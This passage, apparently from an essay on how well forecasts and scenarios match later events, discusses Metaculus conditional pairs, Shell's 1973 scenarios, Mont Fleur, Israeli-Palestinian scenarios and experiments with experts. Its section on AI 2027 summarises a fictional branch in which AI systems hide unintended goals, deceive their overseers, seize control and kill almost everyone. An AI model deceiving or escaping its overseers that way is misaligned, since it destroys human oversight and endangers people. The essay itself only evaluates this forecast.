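If the models were well calibrated, their best projections should have come from the scenarios closest to reality. They did in 57 percent of 42 comparisons. In the rest, a projection from a less realistic scenario, or from weeks after a new variant had taken over, did at least as well, so some projections were accurate despite wrong assumptions. As a better test, Howerton and colleagues suggest rerunning the old models with the values that turned out to be true, so that any remaining error would come from the models.

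The hub's scenarios also helped officials choose between policies. Two rounds compared futures with and without new boosters, and informed the 2022 decision to recommend them for a wide range of ages. Officials needed to know the difference between those futures, but only one of them happened, so an accurate projection for that branch does not show that the projected difference was right.

### Do conditional forecasts come true?

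Forecasting websites have the same difficulty with questions about pairs of events. Metaculus, one of the largest, lets people forecast a question twice, once assuming that an earlier event happens and once assuming that it doesn't. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* explains that only the forecast for the branch that occurs is scored. One early pair asked whether the Democrats would win the 2024 presidential election if the United States defaulted on its debt, and whether they would win if it didn't. The United States did not default, so the forecasts for the default branch, which was the reason for asking, remain untested.

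Only one branch occurs at each branch point, so a single case can't show how much an event changes the probability of an outcome. Suppose forecasters give an outcome a probability of 0.6 if an event happens and 0.4 if it doesn't. If the event happens, the outcome is evidence about the 0.6 but not the 0.4, and the claim that the event adds 0.2 depends on both. Testing that claim takes almost 100 comparable cases with the event and almost 100 without it. Even then, whatever caused the event may also have caused the difference.

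Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* tournament had about 60 conditional questions over 14 months, and Metaculus announced the winners in February 2025. The ranking does not show whether the conditional forecasts were well calibrated or better than ordinary ones, and there appears to be no published analysis of either question. Sixty questions with one scored branch each would also be a small sample, slightly below the 70 cases needed to tell 0.50 from 0.67.

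The forum post *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts* checked some forecasts that depended on the result of the 2020 American election. For example, forecasters expected the United States to rank between 17th and 20th in the *World Happiness Report*, and it ranked 15th. Labour force participation seemed harder to forecast than other outcomes, perhaps because no financial market offered a price to copy, though the post calls this speculation. These examples illustrate how to score conditional forecasts, but a few questions about one election are too few to show how accurate such forecasts usually are.

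A separate question is whether people change their minds as they said they would. The fairest test would compare a forecaster's last conditional forecast before an event with their first ordinary forecast after it. In the customs union example, the forecaster expected to put the chance of leaving at 0.22 if the anti-union party entered government. If the party enters and the forecaster says 0.15, they may have underestimated how reluctant they would be to change their mind. Or the party may have entered as a weak junior partner, which the original question ignored. It would take many such cases to tell the two explanations apart.

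No good test of numerical trees against outcomes seems to exist for long-range forecasts, and the conditional trees about AI can't be tested this way until their 2030 questions resolve. There is already some reason to doubt those trees, since the concerned participants more than halved their conditional forecast for AI disasters just by thinking about it for longer.

### Tests on language models

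Language models make some of these experiments easier to run, because researchers can ask the same model thousands of questions and control what it has read. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) tested whether models revise their forecasts sensibly when given new information, using human forecasters for comparison. The models' revisions were often inconsistent or too small. A model that revises its forecast too little after a triggering event would be a poor automatic monitor of a branch point with near-even odds, even if its first forecast was good.

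Other tests check whether related forecasts contradict each other. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) takes its name from a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If a model gives a 0.50 probability that a budget passes, but 0.30 each to "passes and the coalition lasts" and "passes and the coalition collapses", someone could sell the model bets on the two combined outcomes for 0.60, buy a bet on the budget passing from it for 0.50, and keep 0.10 in every future. One part of the test gives models 60 days of returns for two assets labelled only A and B. The models then estimate the probability that each asset's next return will fall in a given range, and the probability that both will.

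*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) applies a similar check to real events from ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions for AI systems. It adds the opposite of each event, versions with a higher or lower threshold, and rewordings, then asks for the probability of each. Such tests can't measure accuracy, since a model that gives every budget a 50% chance of passing and a 50% chance of failing is perfectly consistent but can't distinguish budgets that are likely to pass from those that aren't.

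Forecasts about branches not taken can be tested only in a world that can be run more than once. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) sets its forecasting questions in simulated worlds. In a simulation, researchers can return to the same fork, add or remove one event, and run both versions 100 times. This would test the event's effect directly and supply the comparable cases that politics and pandemics never provide. Good forecasts in a simulation are evidence about real forks only as far as the simulated world behaves like the real one, which has to be checked against real outcomes.

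## Narrative scenarios tested against outcomes

Most written scenarios carry no probabilities, so forecasters can't grade them with a logarithmic or Brier score. But planners who publish a set of scenarios leave some futures out, sometimes give dates, and claim that one event would lead to another. Later events can contradict any of these if the planners wrote them down beforehand.

### Shell before the 1973 oil shock

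In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers cut their output and embargoed some of their customers. By January 1974 the official price of the main Gulf crude had roughly quadrupled, to $11.65 a barrel. Shell (2013) credits its scenarios of that year with billions of dollars in gains, because the company sold refineries and other installations or decided not to replace them.

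The contemporary record shows a smaller success. In September 1972 Wack's team showed senior managers six scenarios in two families. In the A family, an oil supply disruption came in 1975, when the producers' price agreement with the oil companies was due for renegotiation. These scenarios then split according to whether private companies, governments or nobody dealt with the shortage. If nobody did, an energy crisis followed. In the B family there was enough oil because of ten years of low economic growth, general goodwill or the three miracles. The team also gave managers a date to watch, 1976, by which it expected most producers to reach the technical limit of their capacity.

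The oil disruption came two years early, was triggered by a war instead of a negotiation, and raised prices more than any of Shell's scenarios had. Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974 and worked on the scenario team, compared the original scenario books in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). In the January 1973 book, all three A scenarios had a break in oil prices and supply before 1980, but the highest price in any scenario was $6.15.

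Wack described the A family as the most likely outcome, so easy supplies until 1980 would have proved the team wrong. But other companies also foresaw supply problems. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, mentions a BP study that predicted that action by OPEC, the producers' organisation, would limit supply. According to Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, several oil companies warned governments of coming shortages. Shell's success is therefore good evidence that people in the industry understood the producers, but it does little to show that scenarios were a better way to reach that understanding.

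Some of the story also took shape after the 1973 oil shock. Wack's 1985 account presents "the rapids" as the central image of the 1973 scenarios, but Jefferson dates the term to a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the embargo. Turnbull, who consulted Wack's papers, describes a river diagram from the September 1972 presentation, but could not find the planning report itself and relied on a summary from October 1974. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the famous image existed before the shock.

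Fosbrook cites former Shell planners who call it an urban legend that scenarios let the company anticipate the oil crises, and traces the legend largely to business journalists and publishers. Turnbull accepts much of this criticism but found evidence in the papers that the forecasts did influence Shell.

The size of that influence is uncertain. Wack reported that after the 1972 presentations no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. Jan Choufoer, who coordinated refining, was one manager who acted on them. He wanted to build more plants that turn heavy fuel oil into petrol and other light products, because customers could replace heavy fuel oil with coal or gas but had no easy substitute for the light products. The investment paid off when prices rose. But according to Cabanes, Roger and Doganova (2023), in *Case study*, the scenarios supported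 an idea that Choufoer already had.

Scenarios also encouraged a costly mistake. In a 1971 scenario, coal and nuclear power grew at the expense of oil, and in 1973 Shell bought half of a company developing a new type of nuclear reactor. It gave up its share in 1981, after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably. Jimmy Davidson, who had headed the planning department, recalled that the scenario team's work led directly to Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. An estimate of what scenarios earned for Shell would have to subtract such losses.

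### The 1976 scenario bundles

Selten and Perlmutter's scenario bundles for the Persian Gulf were bolder than Shell's scenarios because they predicted a single response to each initiating event. This means a bundle can clearly fail, but only if its initiating event happens. Saudi Arabia never tried to take over the United Arab Emirates, for example, so nobody knows whether Iran would have agreed to the predicted defence pact.

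The larger failure was in the list of actors, where the experts had recorded the aims and fears of the Shah's government as Iran's. The revolution they had thought very unlikely overthrew the Shah in early 1979, and the new rulers' aims and fears were very different. Any prediction that depended on Iran's preferences, including the pact, no longer had a basis. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990.

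A full test of the method would compare the predicted and actual responses for every bundle whose initiating event later occurred. With only 14 bundles, few would qualify. The events that analysts consider plausible enough to develop are also not a random sample of what happens. Even a good score on those few bundles would therefore be weak evidence of how well the method handles surprises such as the revolution.

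### Mont Fleur and South Africa's transition

In September 1991 a group of South African officials, academics, trade unionists and business people met at the Mont Fleur conference centre near Stellenbosch, while the white government was negotiating with the African National Congress (ANC) and other parties. Adam Kahane of Shell led the discussions. According to Reos Partners, a consultancy that Kahane later helped to found, the group met again in November 1991 and March 1992. In July 1992 a newspaper published the group's four scenarios for the years to 2002, and *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* in Deeper News reprinted them.

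The scenarios follow from three yes-or-no questions:

1. Do the parties negotiate a settlement? If not, the result is Ostrich, in which an unrepresentative government stays in power.
2. Is the transition quick and decisive? If not, the result is Lame Duck, a long transition under a weak government.
3. Are the new government's economic policies sustainable? If not, the result is Icarus, in which heavy public spending crashes the economy. If they are, the result is Flight of the Flamingos, in which, as the Mail & Guardian retold it, everyone in the society rises slowly and together.

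The parties agreed on an interim constitution in November 1993, and the ANC won the first election open to all races in April 1994. The new government kept spending under control, and the economy grew by about 3 percent a year to 2002. The answers to the first and third questions were therefore yes. The answer to the second is open to argument, because the interim constitution required the ANC to share power with its main rivals, which somewhat resembles the Lame Duck scenario. The power-sharing cabinet began to break up in 1996, but it had not paralysed the government.

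Answering yes at all three forks leads to Flight of the Flamingos, the scenario in which all South Africans rise together. Instead, unemployment grew, inequality remained among the highest in the world, and by 2002 about five million people had HIV. The forks described the politics well, but the shared gains in the end state did not follow from them.

The four scenarios together could hardly have failed, because each question had to be answered yes or no and every combination of answers led to one of them. The riskier claims are about branches South Africa did not take, such as the claim that a popular government with few constitutional limits would overspend and cause a crash.

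Mont Fleur's supporters can reply that it was meant to steer the country away from Icarus. This is plausible, since the participants included Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, who later ran the finance ministry and the central bank. But both were already shaping the ANC's economic policy, and Mont Fleur was one of several such exercises. Foresight for Development's *Scenarios of change in South Africa* lists others, including the earlier "High Road" and "Low Road" scenarios that the business executive Clem Sunter presented to ANC leaders before the settlement. In a satire from December 1992, available from South African History Online, a panellist complains that all the major exercises share the plot of a medieval morality play, with hell on one side and heaven on the other. If several exercises gave leaders the same warning, nobody can tell from the outcome which of them mattered.

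### Five futures for Israelis and Palestinians

Stein, Barnett and twelve colleagues, including Lebow, deliberately chose a horizon close enough to test their reasoning when they wrote *Five Scenarios of the Israel-Palestinian Relationship in 2002* (1998). They also promised to report regularly in the same journal, so that hindsight could not change their memory of what they had thought.

They met three times between February 1997 and February 1998. Israel and the Palestinians were then partway through the Oslo process, a series of interim agreements that had given the Palestinian National Authority, led by Yasser Arafat, control of parts of the West Bank and Gaza. The group described the possible situations in 2002 with four yes-or-no questions:

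- Is there significant violence?
- Have the two sides negotiated an agreement, even an interim one?
- Do the Palestinians hold more territory than in 1997?
- Do they have an independent state, as opposed to autonomy?

These give 2⁴ = 16 outcomes. Nobody in the group thought any outcome was possible without significant violence, so they removed eight. They removed three more as politically impossible, which left five. No Palestinian leader would sign an agreement that left the territory unchanged, with or without a state, and Israel would not withdraw to make room for a state without an agreement.

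At the first meeting, a negotiated two-state solution drew the quickest and strongest support of any outcome. The scholars became much less confident in it once they listed what it required. They found four paths to it, and all four depended on a secular Palestinian leadership, no large rise in violence, and Palestinian acceptance of only symbolic Israeli concessions in Jerusalem. They gave no probabilities, so the size of the shift is unknown, but it was in the right direction.

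The table gives one path to each outcome and what happened on it. All five include violence.

| Outcome in 2002 | One published path | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, more territory, a state | Labor returns to power under Ehud Barak and negotiates | Barak won in May 1999, but the Camp David summit failed in July 2000 |
| Agreement, more territory, autonomy | A stable Israeli government offers further interim deals | Deals in 1998 and 1999 added territory, but Israeli troops returned to much of it in 2002 |
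| No agreement, 1997 territory, a state | Arafat declares independence on 4 May 1999 | Arafat postponed the declaration |
| No agreement, 1997 territory, autonomy | Israelis lose faith in the Authority, and the stalemate lasts | The closest match, but violence went much further |
| No agreement, more territory, autonomy | Israel ends the talks and imposes its own settlement | This did not happen by 2002 |

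The first path deserves the closest look because its starting event occurred. Stein and colleagues wrote that Labor's return "will initiate a process leading to a two-state solution", and Barak took the process further than any previous Israeli leader. Most of the conditions they had listed also held until the Camp David summit, since the Authority's leadership was secular, the peace treaties with Egypt and Jordan survived and violence had not greatly increased. The missing condition was a comfortable Jewish majority in parliament, since three parties left Barak's coalition just before the summit.

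The talks broke down largely over matters that both sides had yet to settle, and Jerusalem was among the hardest, so this missing majority is at most a partial explanation for the scenario's failure. The scholars had assumed symbolic concessions in Jerusalem in all four paths, which removed one of the most important forks from the tree. Because the paths shared this assumption, they were much less reassuring than four independent paths would have been.

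Other starting events also occurred without the expected results. One path to two states involved a warm peace between Israel and Syria, perhaps after a change of regime in Damascus. Israeli-Syrian talks failed in early 2000, and when Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, died that June, his son took over and no peace followed.

In September 2000, the Israeli opposition leader Ariel Sharon visited the holy site in Jerusalem that Jews call the Temple Mount and Muslims call the Noble Sanctuary. Protests and shooting followed and grew into the second intifada, a Palestinian uprising. Talks at Taba in January 2001 ended without an agreement, and Sharon defeated Prime Minister Ehud Barak in an election the next month. Suicide bombings continued, and one at a hotel in Netanya in March 2002 killed 30 people. Israel then sent its army back into most Palestinian cities in the West Bank. By the end of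 2002, the conflict had killed more than 2,000 people.

On the group's four questions, this is the fourth outcome, with violence, no final agreement, no additional territory and no state. But Stein and colleagues had assumed that violence in that scenario would stay too low for Israelis to demand a return to Palestinian areas, and they wrote that Israel's government had little desire to go back in. The scenario was roughly right about the end state but wrong about how events would lead there.

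The third question also left out a possibility, since it allowed Palestinian territory in 2002 to be the same size as in 1997 or larger, but not smaller. Stein and colleagues mentioned reoccupation several times, as a response to an Islamist revolution in Jordan or a declaration of independence, and called it politically and militarily costly. But they never gave it its own end state. An aid agency that had tested its West Bank projects against all five scenarios would not have tested them against the Israeli army's return.

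The group's unanimous expectation of violence proved correct and was a useful correction to the optimism of the peace process. It was also fairly safe, since violence had accompanied the process from the start and the scholars did not say how much they expected. The exercise identified the outcome no better than a 1998 forecast of no change, which would have been right on all four questions. However, its list of conditions gave readers much more to check.

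The group's unanimous view could easily have been proved wrong, which makes this one of the better designed cases. A signed agreement creating a Palestinian state without violence, for example, would have contradicted it. The group had also planned to name early signs for each scenario, consider disruptive surprises and rank the scenarios by likelihood, but it published before doing any of this. The only dated sign was Arafat's deadline of May 1999.

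Three of the scholars (Lebow, Janice Gross Stein and Steven Weber) and Steven Bernstein defended this kind of forward reasoning in a 2000 article, *God Gave Physics the Easy Problems*. The most valuable part of the group's design was its promise to compare its reasoning with events, but it does not appear to have published an assessment of the five scenarios after 2002. Such an assessment would have shown whether the scholars blamed their assumptions, their logic or bad luck.

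Some later events resemble the paths more closely. Israel began building a separation barrier in 2002 and withdrew from Gaza without an agreement in 2005, much as in the paths where it acts alone. But the scenarios were for 2002, and some event will fit almost any scenario if there is no deadline.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Its AI systems become better than the best human programmers in March 2027 and then speed up AI research. In October 2027, a leak reveals evidence that the newest system is pursuing goals its makers did not intend. The story splits when a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using that system.

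On one branch the committee continues, because a Chinese rival is close behind. The AI systems deceive their overseers, gain control and kill almost everyone by 2030. On the other branch the company slows down, brings in outside researchers and builds systems it can understand, and humans keep control, though a small group of them holds enormous power. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first ending as the more plausible continuation. They then returned to the branch point and wrote the second by asking what would most likely keep humans in control.

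Unlike most scenarios, this one has many dated, measurable claims before its fork. In early 2026 the group graded the claims for 2025. Most of the descriptive claims were on schedule, but progress on the measurable ones was very roughly 65 percent as fast as predicted. For example, the group had expected AI agents to solve 85 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the middle of 2025. The best published score that summer was about 75 percent.

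At 65 percent of the predicted speed, the 23 months between publication and the superhuman programmer predicted for March 2027 would become about 35, moving that event to around March 2028. This is a rough extrapolation from a single year, and the rate of progress may change. Kokotajlo and colleagues also graded themselves, and the average depends on which measures they included. But their published claims are precise enough for anyone else to repeat the grading, which makes this a much stronger test than Shell's or Mont Fleur's.

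The grading gives almost no evidence about which branch is more likely. Faster or slower progress on a programming test changes when the committee would face its decision, but is about equally likely before either ending. Better signposts would be whether developers find evidence of hidden goals in their systems and whether they then stop using those systems. These observations could begin to favour one branch before October 2027.

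Some of the co-authors expected the main milestones to come later than 2027 even when they published the story. A delay of a year or two would make the title wrong but would not refute their account of what happens once AI systems can do AI research. Testing that account would require stating how long a delay would count against it.

### Do scenarios improve judgement?

A scenario set that fails to anticipate the future could still help its users think better. Experiments on this question had mostly used students until *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reported three studies with experts. In one earlier student experiment, people became less confident in their forecasts after using scenarios, and in another they became more confident.

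Phadnis and colleagues held workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency in the United States. The participants, who included transport executives, company owners and government planners, judged investments such as roads, rail lines and ports over a 30-year horizon. A few days before the workshop, they said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers assigned each person to one of three or four scenarios. Participants spent the morning discussing their scenario and judging the investments in it, and the afternoon hearing how the investments fared in the others. They answered the same questions again at midday and at the end of the day.

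Experts at the transport department had changed 55 percent of their 343 judgements by the end of the day, and those at the port had changed 70 percent of 285. But overall confidence barely changed. At the port, it averaged 81.1 percent before the workshop and 81.4 percent after. Scenarios did not make these experts more cautious in general, although practitioners often recommend them as a remedy for overconfidence.

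The midday answers show the effect of a single scenario. Of the judgements that changed at the port, 47 percent became more favourable and 53 percent less favourable. When the investment looked useful in the participant's scenario, 63 percent of the changed judgements became more favourable. When it looked wasteful, 69 percent became less favourable. Participants who had been certain beforehand were about half as likely to change their minds.

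This is partly to be expected from the design, because the participants' own votes decided which investments counted as useful in their scenario. A vivid scenario moved people towards the investments that suited it, although nobody had told them the scenario was likely. A planner who reads only one scenario may therefore judge worse than before.

In the third study, which gave the most encouraging result, experts chose among four ways of investing, from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for later decisions. After they had worked with several scenarios, the share choosing specific projects, the least flexible option, fell from 65 to 50 percent, and the share choosing one of the more flexible options rose from 12 to 23 percent.

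The evidence for that shift is weaker than 351 pairs of answers would normally provide, because they came from 27 people who each answered 13 questions, and one person's answers tend to move together. None of the studies had a control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. Some experts might have changed their answers after any day of discussion with colleagues, or just because they were asked again. Flexibility is also not always better, since waiting to build a needed railway has drawbacks. It will take decades to learn whether the new judgements were more accurate.

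The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviewed 52 studies of scenarios and found "little compelling evidence" for the larger claims about their benefits. Many studies described exercises that seemed to have gone well, but few compared organisations that used scenarios with those that did not. The only study it found that measured company performance covered two British industries, water supply and information technology consulting, and linked scenario use to higher profits and returns on capital. Phadnis and colleagues point out that the cause could run the other way, since strong companies may be more likely to pay for scenario planning.

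The review also found no study that returned to organisations after a scenario exercise to see whether their strategies had held up. This matters because scenarios are mainly meant to produce a strategy that works tolerably well in many futures.

Scenario studies also often left out surprises. An American commission on national security examined 20 of them in 1999 and found that they mostly extended current concerns. In another comparison, only half of 22 scenario studies included a sudden break, and none of those based on computer models did. The review also reports that managers may reject a scenario if it contains a threat they can do nothing about.

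Researchers at RAND, including Robert Lempert, wrote the review. Lempert has developed computer-based methods for finding robust strategies, and the review recommends such methods, so its criticism of ordinary scenario planning may partly reflect a preference for a rival approach. But its main finding is that studies are missing, and any reader could refute that by producing them. Five years later, Phadnis and colleagues still found hardly any experiments.

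### "Not meant to predict"

Practitioners reply that people who test scenarios against events misunderstand their purpose. In a video on Shell's website, the legal scholar Philip Bobbitt says that perhaps the worst temptation in scenario planning is to think that "it's about the future", when it is about how to make decisions now. Cabanes and colleagues write that the value of Shell's scenarios always lay in leading people to act on a new view of the future, not in prediction.

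This is a fair reply to the complaint that three of the four Mont Fleur stories did not happen, since at most one of several mutually exclusive scenarios can come true. But anyone who gives this reply can't also use successful predictions as proof that the method works. Cabanes and colleagues make this defence in an article whose title credits Shell with having anticipated the 1973 crisis. If the resemblance between scenarios and events counts as evidence, the misses count too; otherwise, the evidence has to come from what people did.

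The 1972 scenarios are usually cited to show that scenarios should prepare people rather than predict events. Wack accepted that standard, and by it the scenarios did poorly at first. They foresaw a disruption, but two thirds of the decision centres did not prepare for it. Wack called this reaction a shock and redesigned the scenarios.

The claim that scenarios improve preparation can be tested. A company with twenty regional offices could give ten of them, chosen at random, a scenario exercise and give the others an equally long planning meeting without scenarios. Each office would record its plans and what would make it change them. After an unexpected event, the company could compare how quickly the two groups responded and how much they lost. The test would not require the scenarios to come true, but the result could still count against them, for example if offices spent heavily on a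 branch that never happened, as Shell did on its reactor.

A real surprise may take years to arrive, so researchers could instead give both groups the same invented crisis, one that was in none of the scenarios. Independent judges would then rate the responses without knowing which group had done the exercise. This would show whether scenarios teach people to cope with change in general or only to recognise the futures described in them.
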